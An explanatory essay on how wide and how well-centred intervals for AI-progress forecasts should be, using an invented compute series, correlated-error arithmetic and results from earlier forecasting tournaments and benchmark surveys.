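An interval can miss because it is too narrow or because its centre is wrong, and each problem needs a different fix. Suppose a forecaster expects the invented compute series to grow by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, with independent yearly shocks that have a standard deviation of 0.3, and treats both numbers as known. The 95% interval then extends 0.6 orders of magnitude either side of the central forecast after one year, 1.2 after four and 1.8 after nine.

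If only one of the two assumptions (average growth of 0.6 and shocks of 0.3) is wrong, the shocks could be 0.45 or growth could average 0.9.

| Years ahead | Coverage if shocks are 0.45 | Coverage if growth is 0.9 | Widening needed for 95% coverage if growth is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 83% | 1.4 times |
| 4 | 81% | 48% | 1.9 times |
| 9 | 81% | 15% | 2.4 times |

At one year, coverage is almost the same in the world with larger shocks as in the world with faster growth. With larger shocks, half the outcomes outside the interval are above it and half are below, but with faster growth, 99% are above it.

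Making every interval 1.5 times as wide is enough at all horizons if the shocks are larger than expected. If growth is faster than expected, the intervals need more widening as the horizon lengthens. The widened interval at nine years then runs from 1.2 to 9.6 orders of magnitude, and its lower half, up to 5.4, would contain the outcome only about once in 740 times. An interval with the correct centre would run from 6.3 to 9.9, giving the same coverage with less than half the width.

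The recent misses look more like errors in the central estimates. In early 2025 Todd did not know whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or return to the old trend, so he often forecast a value halfway between the two, but progress stayed on the faster trend. He had also underestimated how quickly benchmark scores rise when growth is exponential. If a score has risen from 2% to 4%, it is more likely to go from 10% to 20% in the same amount of time than from 10% to 12%. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025. Cotra also concluded that she should have used growth over the previous year rather than the previous seven years.

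This does not mean forecasters should always follow the latest trend. By August 2025 progress had fallen short of the fastest scenario Greenblatt had considered plausible, despite much larger training runs. Nobody in early 2025 could have known which way to move the centre of a forecast. A forecaster unsure which of two trends would continue needed an interval that covered both, because a narrow one centred between them could miss either.

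### Misses with a common cause

All five typical forecasts in Todd's comparison were too low. If the errors were independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, this would happen about 3% of the time. But the same AI models solve mathematics problems, write code and earn revenue, so one unexpected improvement can make several forecasts too low at once.

If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5 and the errors follow bell curves, the chance that all five forecasts are too low rises to 17%. The average of *n* such errors is only as informative as the average of

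*n* / [1 + 0.5(*n* − 1)]

independent errors. For five questions, that is 1.7. Adding questions can never raise it above 2, so a hundred correlated questions about one period would still be worth fewer than two independent ones.

There is good evidence for a common cause. The acceleration Epoch AI found was mainly in programming and mathematics, and FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's tasks all depend heavily on those skills. In January, Cotra also gave a median forecast of 169 for the Epoch Capabilities Index at the end of 2026, but Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November. That index is also a benchmark measure, so the miss adds little independent evidence.

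Forecasters' errors are also correlated, because forecasters read the same research and see the same trends. LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months. If hundreds of people make the same mistake about one model release, their misses provide little more evidence than a single miss would.

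The choice of questions also affects the result. Fast progress is more likely on benchmarks where AI developers are trying to raise their scores than in GDP or employment. A comparison based mostly on benchmarks therefore can't show that forecasts of AI's effects in general are too slow.

### Earlier tournaments

Forecasts for 2025 were considerably more accurate than Todd's comparison might suggest. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares survey medians with year-end results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were also about right on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and fairly close on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. They underestimated progress on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench by 20 percentage points. For OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, they forecast 60% and the result was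 72.6%.

Some of these forecasts were too low, but the survey does not show the large, general underestimate that Todd found over a different period. His FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2026 was lower than the survey's forecast for the end of 2025. The survey evidence also concerns median forecasts, and accurate medians do not show that the forecasters' intervals had the right width.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a review of its 2022 tournament, finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on short-term questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Neither superforecasters nor experts outperformed simple algorithms.

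These accuracy scores depend on both the centre and the width of a forecast, so two groups can have similar scores even if one is better centred and the other has more realistic intervals. The energy-cost forecasts, in which experts' intervals did worse than those of simple models, are stronger evidence on coverage. They suggest that experts can be overconfident about technology, but energy costs change much more slowly than AI capabilities, so these forecasts can't show how much wider AI forecasters should make their intervals.

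### From 18 months to 20 years

Eighteen months is less than a tenth of the period covered by a 20-year forecast. To estimate the coverage of 95% intervals with a standard error of about 5 percentage points, a forecaster needs roughly 20 independent outcomes. Collecting them from separate 20-year periods in a single series would take 400 years. The hindcasts of technology costs avoided this problem by combining many technologies, but applying their results to AI means assuming that forecast errors for those technologies are a useful guide to errors for AI.

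Long forecasts also fail for different reasons than short ones. Suppose the growth rate in the invented series follows a random walk, with yearly changes of 0.1. If the forecaster knows the current growth rate, those changes account for about 5% of the variance in the error after two years and 93% after twenty. Correct coverage over two years would mainly show that the forecaster had estimated the ordinary yearly shocks well. It would barely test the assumption about how the growth rate changes, which matters most for the 20-year interval.

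For the same reason, Grok 4's position above Epoch AI's 2025 limit is weak evidence about whether the projection's interval for 2050 is too narrow. Suppose the invented series was forecast to grow by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year but has grown by 0.9 a year for the past 18 months. The forecast is now 0.45 orders of magnitude too low. If the faster growth continues, the error will reach 6 orders of magnitude twenty years into the forecast, but if growth returns to 0.6 now, the error will stay at 0.45.
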